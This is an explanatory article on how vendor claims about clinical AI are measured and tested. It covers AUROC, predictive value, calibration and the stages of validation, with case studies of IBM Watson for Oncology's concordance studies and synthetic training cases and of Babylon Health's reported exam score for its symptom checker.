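# What failed clinical AI deployments reveal about validating vendor capability claims

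## How claims about clinical AI are measured and tested

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses statistical or machine-learning models in patient care. It estimates people's risk of falling ill, reads scans, suggests treatments, drafts notes and, more recently, answers patients' questions. Its makers publish figures on how well it works, and hospitals, clinics and patients rely on them, often with little other evidence. Several products have done worse in outside tests or daily use than their makers claimed. The published figures may still have been accurate, but for different patients or for a task that only resembles the one in the clinic.

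Much of this software is clinical decision support, meaning tools that use a particular patient's information to give a clinician something to act on, such as a score or an alert. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) dates the first efforts to the 1970s. Most hospitals now keep electronic health records, so a model can recalculate a patient's risk whenever a new laboratory result or blood pressure reading arrives. A high score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, prompts staff to give antibiotics and fluids sooner. A high score for general deterioration can bring an emergency team to the bedside. False alarms lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and staff who stop paying attention to alerts.

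### Who builds the software, and what a buyer can see

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates, from the survey answers of 2,203 hospitals, that 81% of US hospitals used AI of some kind in 2025. Seventy percent used it to predict how inpatients would fare, and 73% used software that turns a recording of a consultation into a written note. Among hospitals with predictive models, 74% had some from the company that supplies their record system, 68% had some from another company, and 55% had developed some themselves, which Richwine and colleagues think mostly means adapting a commercial model. For generative AI, which produces text, outside companies were the most common source, at 85%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that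 the share of hospitals unsure who developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, though some of that increase may be due to how people answered the survey.

When a hospital decides whether to buy a clinical AI model, the vendor's figures are often the only ones it has. This is partly because the hospital can't measure the model on its own patients until someone has connected it to the hospital's records, which usually happens after the contract is signed. Even then, not all hospitals check. Huang and colleagues found that in 2024, 71% of hospitals with such models had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them.

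Access to evidence is also limited. Makers who want to sell in the European Union have to submit clinical evidence, but outsiders cannot read it, so published papers are often all that a buyer can consult. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed 173 radiology products on the European market in March 2023 and found no peer-reviewed papers for 34% of them. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier count from 2020, 45% were independent of the vendor. Formal health technology assessments, which weigh a product's benefits against its costs, exist for only a small proportion of AI products, according to *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation*, a study of purchasing in Britain's National Health Service. Some vendors give only their customers a full account of how they built a model, as was the case for the model that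 Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

### The parts of a capability claim

A capability claim is a statement by a developer or seller about how well a system performs a task. In an advertisement, it may be only a percentage. The clinicians and other prospective users interviewed for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European study, wanted vendors to explain what the tool is for, what it adds to the best existing method, which data went into it, how they validated it, and where it fails. These questions overlap with the seven parts a claim needs before anyone can test it.

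Testing a claim about clinical AI starts with defining the task, which needs more precision than it usually gets. Finding a nodule on a lung scan, for example, is a different task from judging whether the nodule is cancer. The patient population also needs to be defined, because a model that does well among people already scheduled for cancer surgery may do badly among people visiting a family doctor, of whom far fewer are ill and those who are tend to be at an earlier stage.

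The reference standard is the rule or judgement that decides what counts as the right answer. For a tumour, it may be a pathologist's reading of the tissue. Many conditions have no standard that firm, and a model's score then depends on which one is chosen. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same 198,494 hospital visits and got an AUROC (a measure of accuracy explained below) of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. For products that write text, the standard is often the judgement of a panel of doctors, who may disagree.

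A claim also needs a comparator, which is whatever the system is supposed to match or beat, such as an unaided doctor, an older risk score or current practice. An accuracy of 90% is no improvement if the existing method reaches 92%. The measure is the statistic itself. The software version matters because vendors retrain and replace models under the same product name, and a result for the old version may not apply to the new one. Conditions of use include who enters the data, how good the images are, who reads the output and how much time that person has. A seller can get a different number from the same software by changing any other part of the claim.

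### The accuracy measures

Most predictive models give each patient a score or a probability, and the first test is whether these rank patients correctly. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic, the leading supplier of US hospital record systems, reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, meaning that it would rank about four in five such pairs correctly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defends the AUROC against critics who call it misleading for rare diseases, but also insists that no AUROC value makes a model useful. The AUROC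 measures only ranking and does not account for the consequences of mistakes.

To act on a score, a hospital must choose a threshold above which the software flags the patient. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied it to 894 women scheduled for surgery and flagged everyone with an estimated probability of 10% or more.

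| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. A sensitivity quoted without its specificity is nearly worthless, since software that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. A higher threshold would spare more women with benign tumours an extensive operation but miss more cancers. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%.

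Both of those measures start from patients whose true condition is known. The doctor looking at an alert has the opposite problem, and for that the relevant figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. In the table it is 414 of 578, or 72%. It depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, in a way that *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives from Bayes' theorem:

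PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the fraction of all patients who are ill and flagged. The denominator is that fraction plus the fraction who are well but flagged.

Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients of whom 20% have the disease. It flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are not, so 180 of 260 alerts are right, about 69%. Now run it where the prevalence is 2%. It flags 18 of 20 ill patients and 98 of 980 others, and 18 correct alerts out of 116 is about 16%. Staff in the second hospital get more than five false alarms for every real case, from software with the same sensitivity and specificity. (Those two are not quite fixed in practice. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable properties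 of a test but concedes that differences in population and study design can shift them.)

Doctors find this hard to do in their heads. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The sample was small, but the paper also cites an older study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a breast cancer problem wrong. A buyer who reads "90% sensitivity" as "90% of alerts are right" is making a common mistake.

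The last measure, calibration, is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a risk of 10% have or develop the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would reach the threshold for extensive surgery. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a British study that tested two models of ten-year heart disease risk on 2 million patients. The AUROCs were almost identical, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the first.

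Calibration is also the property most likely to worsen when a model is used in a new setting. Disease rates differ between a university hospital and a regional one, laboratories measure things differently, and referral patterns change over the years. Even ADNEX, which ranked patients very well (an AUROC of 0.91), underestimated risk in the 894 women. The number who had cancer was 23% higher than its probabilities implied.

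### The steps of evidence

Researchers broadly agree on the order in which evidence about a medical model should accumulate. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, begins with tests on the developer's own data, then on data from elsewhere, then on live data with the output hidden. Early clinical use comes next, followed by a randomised trial and then monitoring. A vendor can carry out any of these steps itself, so an evaluation is independent only if people outside the vendor's control designed, ran and reported it.

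Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as the data used to build it. Developers may set aside a random portion of their patients for testing, or repeatedly rebuild the model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. This can detect overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its training data and performs poorly on new patients. It cannot detect problems that affect the whole dataset, such as the way one hospital orders tests or codes diagnoses. It also reveals little about average calibration, because predicted and actual disease rates match almost automatically when the model is built and tested on data from the same source.

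External validation tests a model on patients from another place, time or setting. It shows whether the model still ranks patients correctly by risk and whether its probabilities need correcting. A 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its AUROC was 0.69 and its risk estimates were too high and too extreme until researchers refitted it to the local data. That result applies to Innsbruck, and a hospital with different patients would have to run its own test. External validation also usually relies on stored records, which may no longer show the delays and gaps that would hamper the software in daily use. It remains uncommon. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, recorded external or multicentre validation in 5.5% of the publications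 it charted.

Silent evaluation addresses the problem of stored records by running the software on live data and hiding the output from staff. Care goes on as before while researchers compare the predictions with what happens. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstruction in infants with swollen kidneys. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance. The team traced the failure to differences in the patients' ages and the balance of left and right kidneys, and to a change in image format. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. Hiding the output kept staff from acting on the bad predictions, but it also means that a silent evaluation cannot show what clinicians will do with the output.

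Testers have to observe staff using the software to learn whether they read its alerts, how often they override them, how much time the software takes or saves, and whether staff begin to accept its suggestions without checking. Such studies mostly record process measures, which describe what clinicians do, such as rated errors or the quality of their notes. Patient outcomes are what happens to patients, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. Better process is a reason to hope for better outcomes, but outcomes improve only if the alert is correct and arrives in time, the clinician changes the treatment because of it, and the new treatment works better than what the patient would otherwise have had.

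Antonissen and colleagues sort papers on radiology AI on a scale with six levels, from lowest to highest: technical feasibility, the software's accuracy on its own, changes in the radiologist's diagnosis, changes in treatment, effects on health, and effects on costs. Of the 421 newer papers, 57% measured the software's accuracy on its own, and about 24% measured effects on diagnosis, treatment, health or costs.

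A model's accuracy can look good while its use makes patients worse off. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a model might predict that a certain group of patients has a poor chance of benefiting from an aggressive treatment. Doctors withhold the treatment, the patients die, and the deaths count as correct predictions, although some of those patients would have lived with treatment. Monitoring the model's AUROC or calibration after deployment would only make it appear to work.

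Observed use is also hard to interpret because hospitals change for many reasons at once. If deaths fall in the year after installation, the cause may be new staff, a milder winter or a different mix of patients. A randomised trial removes this doubt by randomly assigning the software to patients, clinicians or wards, so that the groups differ systematically only in whether they get it. Of the designs listed, only a randomised trial with patient outcomes as its endpoint directly tests whether the software helps people.

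Randomised trials come last because they are expensive, which is why *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should first learn as much as they can from silent trials and existing data. They are expensive partly because detecting a change in a rare outcome takes many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 10,800 in each group, and one that randomises whole wards needs more. Many trials of machine learning are too small for that and measure a substitute endpoint instead, according to reviews cited in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*. If such a trial finds no difference in deaths, the software may do nothing, or the trial may have been too small to detect the effect. Even a clear result applies only to one version of the software, as used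 by the staff in the trial, and the vendor may have replaced that version by the time the paper appears.

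## IBM Watson for Oncology: training on invented patients

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York under a 2012 agreement and began selling it a few years later. Treatment recommendations are much harder to check than a sepsis score, which researchers can compare with what happens to the patient over the next few days. Each cancer patient gets only one of the treatments being compared, and specialists often disagree about which is better. IBM's evidence for the product was mostly how often its recommendations matched those of a hospital's own doctors.

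### What hospitals bought

In 2017 the medical news site STAT interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI specialists about the product for an investigation that Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. An IBM sales representative had said that the program could find "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's health division, denied that training by a single hospital would bias the advice, saying "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". (IBM later said that she meant Watson in general.) In February 2017 IBM's website referred to "thousands of historical cases". As late as spring 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, told an audience that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their results.

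At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of two US hospitals using the product in 2017, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details and then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The program returned a list of treatments coloured green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for not recommended, along with published studies as support. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. On the day reporters visited, the program suggested a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of them said the attached articles made him more confident in the choice, but he learned nothing new from the advice.

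The program's recommendations came from its training, and it searched the literature separately for supporting articles. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed a mismatch between the two. For some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, the program recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy that Kang normally reserved for patients whose cancer had. The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and the program gave no explanation.

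Kang could ignore the suggestion. A hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, employed no oncologists, and its doctors followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The manager who described this to STAT worked for the hospital's majority owner and thought it was the best use of the product. That may be right, since a generalist with little cancer training would otherwise have treated those patients alone, but these doctors were also the least able to recognise a bad recommendation.

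### How the specialists trained it

STAT's reporters watched five IBM engineers and three Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists train Watson on bladder cancer. The oncologists went through clinical scenarios one by one and decided which colour each treatment should appear in. Good trials covered some scenarios, but there was very little evidence for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon in the room said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, but the doctors still had to choose a colour. The program learned the doctors' preferences, not from whether earlier patients had lived or died.

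Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial, and that doctors who rarely see a given cancer should be able to draw on it. This is a decent case for a product sold as the opinion of Memorial Sloan Kettering, but some customers thought they had bought something broader. A doctor at Jupiter told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation", and the chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that the database held the results of treatments from around the world.

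STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) gave more details about the training. As of July 2017, the number of training cases for each of eight cancers ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The cases were "synthetic": doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had made up the patients. One or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer, and nobody had taken statistical advice on how many cases the program needed.

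The breast cancer part of the program had a repository of 270 patient and tumour attributes, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). A few hundred training cases can include only a tiny fraction of the combinations of attributes that real patients present, so the program had to extrapolate to the rest.

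### The 2017 slides and IBM's reply

STAT's figures came from two slide presentations, which it saw in part. Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave them in June and July 2017. He told IBM's managers that customers and the company's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Some recommendations departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which American oncologists commonly consult. The program was also slow to incorporate new research.

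Norden's example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The program recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab. Bevacizumab's label carries the strongest type of US warning because the drug can cause fatal haemorrhage, and doctors should not give it to anyone with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the case came from system testing and that no real patient had received the advice. It added, fairly, that the episode showed the importance of testing, but IBM was already selling the product.

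The slides also contained complaints, including one from a doctor at Jupiter who told IBM executives that the product was "a piece of s—", that the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, and that staff couldn't use it for most cases. Meanwhile, IBM was presenting Jupiter as a success. Its blog post *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* includes a photograph of Jupiter's tumour board and the story of a lung cancer patient there whom the program had helped to reassure.

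IBM disputed the story, calling it "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). It pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers. IBM also said that 230 hospitals were using its products and gave a figure of 84,000 patients, but both numbers combine the oncology and genomics products. The objection about timing has some force because the slides were a year old, but IBM published nothing to show that the newer releases had fixed the errors.

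No patient is known to have been harmed, but the evidence that none was harmed is weaker than some of the coverage suggested. STAT reported only that the documents did not mention any harm to patients. Morris's article changed this to a statement that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive attributed to STAT the claim that no patients had died. Part of two slide presentations is a poor source of evidence about injuries, and IBM had told STAT in 2017 that it had not yet completed any study of the product's effects on patients.

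### Agreement with the tumour board

The studies IBM did have were concordance studies. Many hospitals discuss cancer cases at a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists choose a treatment. In a concordance study, researchers enter the same patients into the program and count how often its suggested treatments include the board's choice.

The best-known result came from Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported 93% agreement on 638 breast cancers. Three of the eleven authors, including Norden, worked for IBM's health division, and a fourth had retired from IBM Research.

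Enrico Coiera, a professor of health informatics, criticized the figure in *Journal Review* (Coiera, 2018). The board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, and the program processed the cases in 2016. At first the two agreed in 73% of cases. Because treatment had changed in the meantime, the researchers asked the board to review only the cases where it had disagreed with the program, so the agreement rate could not fall.

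The size of this effect depends on how many of the matching decisions the board would have changed if it had reviewed them again too. The board first matched the program in 73% of the 638 cases, or about 466, and disagreed in the other 172. To reach 93%, about 128 of those 172 disagreements must have become matches on the second review. A board that revised so many of its old decisions would probably have revised some of the 466 too. If one in ten of these had moved away from the program's options, the final agreement rate would have been about 86%.

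Coiera also objected to the definition of a match. The researchers counted the board's treatment as a match if the program had put it in either green or orange, but they did not report how many orange options the program typically listed, and a longer list makes a match more likely. If only green counts, the match rate in the first comparison is 46%. The study also left out several rarer types of breast cancer that the program had not been trained on, and it relied on two trained doctors to read the records and enter the data, which may have been the harder part of the work.

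Norden had read the same numbers more generously in IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a post about an earlier version of the Manipal results. The post treats the rise from 73% to 90% after the second look as evidence that the program had kept up with the science. Agreement was only 45% in metastatic cancer, but Norden wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" there, because the doctors had overridden sound recommendations to suit individual patients. That may be true in some cases, but if agreement counts in the program's favour and disagreement doesn't count against it, the study can't produce a bad result. Norden made much the same criticism in the internal slides, describing the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

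### Why the figure changed from hospital to hospital

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies from India, China and South Korea. Seven of them, with 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown:

| Where the program placed the doctors' treatment | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended (green) | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration (orange) | 503 | 29% |
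| Not recommended (red) | 166 | 10% |
| Not among its options | 110 | 6% |

The total of 84% for the first two rows reflects two Indian studies more than Asia as a whole. The Manipal breast cancer study and an earlier one by the same lead author contributed 1,000 of the 1,738 patients.

Agreement rates varied widely between single studies elsewhere. In South Korea, the program's recommendations matched doctors' in 49% of 185 stomach cancer cases, according to a report carried by Pulse Nigeria. Norden attributed this to differences between Korean guidelines for stomach cancer and practice at Memorial Sloan Kettering. A hospital in Copenhagen found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the product. Its doctors complained that the program gave too much weight to American studies. They had tested only 31 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 50%.

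Cost and local practice matter as well. A conference poster from South Korea reported that the national insurance system didn't cover the breast cancer treatment the program recommended most often. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese comparison in which cost was the main reason for disagreement. A doctor in Taipei said that Taiwanese patients often get lower doses than Americans.

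Agreement also varied within China, so country does not fully explain the differences. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 colorectal cancer patients at a Shanghai hospital. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, found 67% agreement for 175 patients at another Chinese hospital. The information staff enter can also change the result. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*, studied a common type of breast cancer in which a gene test helps show who can safely skip chemotherapy. Without the test result, the program could not pick out those patients, and it matched actual practice in only 23% of cases.

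IBM responded to the differences between countries by saying that hospitals could adapt the program to local practice. This would certainly raise agreement. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok adapted it for stomach cancer using Japanese guidelines, but the manager of the program there found that doctors weren't much interested in having it repeat the guidelines they already used.

### Why agreement is not correctness

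A high concordance rate shows that the program and the doctors tend to choose the same treatments, but both may be choosing badly. Where they differ, the program may have chosen better, and those are the only cases in which it could improve on an experienced board's decision. A Dutch company that was working with IBM to bring the product to hospitals in the Netherlands told STAT that it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know whether the program would challenge doctors' thinking.

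Norden conceded part of this in public. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Norden as saying that the Manipal research was not designed to show whether the machine or the doctors were right, but that the 90% figure validated the system as useful. Validating the system would require evidence that its recommendations were right, which the research was not designed to provide.

The comparison is even less reliable when the people making it know which answer came from the computer. Seven of the nine studies in the meta-analysis either did not blind their assessors or did not describe how they had done so. Zhou and colleagues thought this would not affect the results. That is reasonable if a clerk only has to check whether two drug names are the same, but less so if a doctor has to decide whether two similar regimens count as a match, or is reconsidering a case after seeing the program's answer.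 The doctor's opinion of the program could then bias the judgment for or against it.

Suwanvecho and colleagues ran a better test at Bumrungrad, with funding from IBM and several IBM employees as co-authors. They took patients treated in 2017 and 2018 for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer, whose doctors had not seen the program's advice, and paired each treatment with one of the program's green options. The two treatments were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both treatments without knowing which came from the program.

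The panel found the program's option unacceptable in 75 pairs and the doctors' treatment unacceptable in 47, including 28 pairs in which it rejected both. In another 32 pairs it accepted both but preferred the program's option in 18 and the doctors' in 14. A concordance study that counted only green options would have scored all 147 pairs as failures by the program, including the 21 in which the panel thought the two treatments equally good. It would also have treated the doctors as correct in the 47 pairs where their own colleagues found their treatment unacceptable.

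The study partly favoured the doctors, because "acceptable" meant consistent with practice at Bumrungrad, where they worked. It also partly favoured the program, because the researchers included only patients for whom its suggestions were available in Thailand. Some treatments from 2017 were out of date by the time the panel met in 2019, which could have lowered the ratings of both. Nobody reviewed the 166 identical pairs, so the study did not count any mistakes that the program and the doctors shared. Still, it estimated how often local specialists would refuse to give the program's first choice (75 of 313 cases, or 24%), which a concordance rate cannot measure.

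Some evidence suggests that the program could help. The same paper cites a study of high-risk breast cancer in which a tumour board using the program changed its decision in 5% of cases, and the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. Adherence to guidelines is a process measure, and whether those patients did better is unknown.

### The MD Anderson project and the sale of the business

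Accounts of Watson's failure often include a project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, but that project involved a different product. MD Anderson began working with IBM in 2012 on its own Oncology Expert Advisor, which was supposed to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, offer advice on their care and match them with clinical trials. The hospital shelved it in late 2016 after spending $62.1 million. University of Texas auditors then found that the hospital had mishandled procurement and contract management, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. The auditors were reviewing the hospital's spending, so their findings are not evidence about the quality of Watson for Oncology's advice. The project leader, Lynda Chin, did give STAT a technical reason for the difficulties, saying that teaching the machine to read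 medical records, with their abbreviations and errors, was much harder than anyone had expected.

IBM spent almost $5 billion on health care acquisitions from 2015, according to Low (2018), and Kelly said the company had "bet the ranch" on the field. By the middle of 2018 it was laying off staff in the health division and scaling back part of its hospital business. In January 2022 IBM announced the sale of the division's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which renamed the business Merative. The sale is weak evidence about the medical quality of the cancer product, because the fees, consulting costs and typing also gave hospitals reason to avoid it.

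### Were the invented patients to blame?

Memorial Sloan Kettering started training Watson for Oncology on historical patient cases in 2014. It said that IBM then found synthetic cases more suitable, because old records reflect old standards of care and show only the treatments that particular patients happened to get. This is a reasonable objection to the usual lesson drawn from the STAT documents, that IBM should have trained the program on real patients. In lung cancer, one set of conference results had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic disease within a week, and a program trained on five years of records would have learned mostly outdated treatments.

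Training on real records would not have prevented most of the known failures either. A program trained on what Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had actually prescribed would still have learned the preferences of one wealthy American hospital, and the doctors in Copenhagen would have had the same complaint. A few hundred real lung cancer patients might not have included anyone like the bleeding patient, whereas a doctor making up cases can include one on purpose.

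IBM published nothing to show that the synthetic cases resembled the patients hospitals would enter, a check that Jonathan Chen of Stanford told STAT he would want to see. IBM's executives and website also gave customers the impression that the program had learned from real patients. Neither fault is a reason to avoid invented cases in training, though using them to test a finished system, as researchers later did with ChatGPT Health, raises separate problems. Norden proposed either adding more cases, with a minimum number based on statistical advice, or starting from standard guidelines and adapting them to each country.

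I think the lack of a proper test before sale was the more serious failure, because such a test could have exposed bad advice whatever its cause.

The Bangkok study needed only the records of fewer than 300 patients, two nurses to enter the data and a panel of four oncologists. It put nobody at risk, because the patients had already been treated. IBM could have repeated it in each country where it planned to sell. The results also suggest that more training cases might not have been enough. Of the eight cancers in Norden's slides, lung cancer had the most training cases, yet the panel rejected the program's choice in 24 of 88 lung cancer pairs and the doctors' choice in 9.

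No regulator in the United States or South Korea required a clinical trial first. Norden told STAT that none was necessary, since nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison fails because the benefit of one chemotherapy over another, unlike that of a parachute, is not obvious to an observer. In the June 2017 slides, he gave managers a different reason for caution: with the product already on sale around the world, a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and might seriously harm the business.

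## Babylon's symptom checker: an exam score as proof of ability

Babylon Health, a London company, offered video appointments with doctors and a symptom checker, a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, listed possible causes and suggested where to seek care. In June 2018 it announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the licensing exam for British general practitioners (GPs), where the average pass mark was 72%. Babylon offered the result as evidence about the advice patients would get, but it had used only 51 questions and marked them generously. These problems weaken the score as evidence, although exam questions have agreed answers and so seem a firmer test than Watson's rate of agreement with tumour boards.

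### The announcement

Babylon presented the result on 27 June 2018 at an event streamed from the Royal College of Physicians in London. A different body, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), sets the exam, which trainees must pass before practising independently. In its press release, *Babylon AI Achieves Equivalent Accuracy With Human Doctors in Global Healthcare First* (2018), the company wrote that its AI could give health advice "on-par with practicing clinicians". Ali Parsa, the founder and chief executive, went a little further and compared it with "top-rated practicing clinicians".

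The release also reported a second test, on 100 invented patients. The software scored 80% for accuracy, while seven doctors scored between 64% and 94%. For safety it scored 97%, against an average of 93.1% for the doctors. Its accuracy was 98% on the conditions GPs see most often. A note said that the service, "for regulatory reasons", provided information and not a medical diagnosis. According to Reuters' *Feeling poorly?* (2018), the company said its technology could assess symptoms better than most physicians.

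### How 51 questions became 81%

Babylon published the details on its website the same week, without outside review, in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018). Ten of the paper's 13 authors worked for the company. The RCGP doesn't publish past exam papers, so the researchers used sample questions from the college and from commercial revision books. Fifteen were in the style of the exam's written paper, and for these the testers gave the software all the facts at once. The other 36 imitated the clinical skills assessment, in which candidates have to question a patient. For these, the testers gave the software the opening complaint and then only the facts it asked for.

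The symptom checker got 13 of the 15 written questions right (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 clinical cases (75.0%). The 81% figure does not appear in the paper, but it is the average of the two percentages, which gives the 15 written questions as much weight as the 36 cases. Counting all 51 equally gives 78%.

Sources also disagree about what the 72% pass mark covers. Razzaki and colleagues describe it as the average for the whole exam, but the press release says it applies to the clinical part alone. If the press release is right, the fair comparison is 75% against 72%, and two more wrong answers would have put the software below the pass mark. With only 36 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 86%. A pass mark is the lowest acceptable score, so beating it does not show that the software beats a typical doctor. Bloomberg's *What's Up, Doc?* got this right,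 but Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs* gave 72% as the average mark of real doctors.

Then there is the marking. An answer counted as right if the correct condition was anywhere in the software's top three. Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, assumed that human candidates had to name the correct one, and complained that Babylon had not reported how often its first choice was right. (This is the same Enrico Coiera who criticised the Manipal study of Watson.)

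The paper does report both first-place and top-three accuracy for another set of 30 published cases, which three doctors also worked through. The software put the right condition first in 70.0% of cases, compared with 75.3% for the doctors. When any of the top three counted, the software scored 96.7% and the doctors 90.3%. On this set, at least, which of them scored higher depended only on the marking rule.

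### The comparison with seven doctors

Babylon's software was a Bayesian network, a map of risk factors, diseases and symptoms with probabilities attached to the links. Health statistics supplied estimates of how common each disease is, and doctors estimated how often it causes each symptom. From a user's answers the program calculated which diseases were likely and which question to ask next. It then chose among six levels of care, from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a later version of the paper, describe a calculation that amounts to this:

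cost of a level of care = sum over diseases of (probability of the disease × harm if a patient who has it gets that level of care) + a penalty that rises with urgency

The program recommended the level of care with the least expected harm, unless the symptoms included a dangerous combination for which fixed rules determined the recommendation. This design is sensible because an unlikely but deadly heart attack can outweigh a probable case of indigestion.

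Babylon tested it on 100 vignettes (invented patients), which outside doctors helped write. Each patient had a condition that the software covered, so the test excluded skin conditions, pregnancy and all children. GPs, some of them Babylon employees but none involved in building the model, played the patients and answered questions from the chatbot and from seven temporary GPs whom Babylon had hired. The software handled all 100 vignettes, and each doctor saw between 47 and 78. The doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the software's list of conditions so that a judge could not tell their answers from the software's. Babylon had not yet released the version it tested, so the results did not apply to the chatbot that patients were using that month.

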